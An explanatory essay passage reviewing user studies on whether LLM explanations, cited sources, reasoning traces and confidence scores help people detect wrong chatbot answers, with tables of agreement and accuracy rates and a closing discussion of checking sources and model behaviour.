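Models don't seem to have special insight into themselves either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. Users therefore have little reason to think a chatbot's account of itself draws on information only it has.

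### What helps people spot a wrong answer

Many people treat a large language model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as at least somewhat faithful. The researchers then gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with answers from an imaginary model that was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

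The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with the model. The last two show how many of their own final answers would be right, first with the model in the experiment and then with one that is right 90% of the time, if people treated its answers in the same way:

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own answers right, model 50% right | Own answers right, model 90% right |
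|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. But sources alone beat sources with explanations only when the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, the combination does better because people gain more from accepting extra right answers than they lose from accepting extra wrong ones. When the model is right 90% of the time, copying every answer would beat all four conditions.

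Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, although everyone had sources for four questions. When the model was wrong and sources were available, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which can't be assumed in general. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

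Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the model's mistake. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other differences in those questions may explain part of the gap.

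Palod and colleagues tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers. They showed high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them with wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, and paid extra for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
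|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

They conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately overall as people who saw both sides. With about 200 judgements per group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be due to chance. However, the two-sided arguments look better where accepting a wrong answer would do the most harm.

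In 83% of cases, participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning itself. A different model had written the argument afterwards, without access to DeepSeek-R1's computation.

### Evidence that people can check

An explanation can still help if it points to something the user can verify. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% of the time after seeing the AIs' answers. Choosing one of the two AIs' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

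One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI described the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see that the answer is element 7, nitrogen, without knowing anything about either AI.

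When explanations cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer for a right one. Gor and colleagues didn't assign the explanations at random, so the systems that cited clues may have differed in other ways. Overall, teams gave explanations as the reason for only 4.4% of their revised guesses, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge. Confidence scores were nearly useless for choosing between answers, and teams that followed them were right 52.3% of the time.

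Players also judged explanations partly by the wrong features. The best predictors of a correct answer included whether the explanation reflected an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. Teams' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

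### Partial understanding or checking?

These results somewhat support the view that partial understanding of a model can already help people decide whether to trust a particular answer. A reader who finds a contradiction, or reasoning that relies on a supposed professor's opinion, has good reason to doubt that answer without understanding the rest of the model. But as with explanations of other black boxes, the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

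The case for checking sources and behaviour is stronger. In another part of the quiz, the AIs could answer without permission unless their team muted them. One team muted an AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Teams relied mainly on an AI's recent accuracy, and Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found the cause of the randomNum error by renaming the inputs and running the model again, without needing to know anything about its internal features.

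Watching a model's behaviour helps only if people find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who never learned the true answers did not adjust to the quality of the model's advice. In the last rounds, the advice changed their minds 89% of the time when they started out unsure. Feedback reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded unsure people 61% of the time.

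Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute may never learn the right answer, unlike quiz players, who learn it within minutes. They would do better to read the cited law than the chatbot's reasoning, if they can tell whether the law supports the answer.
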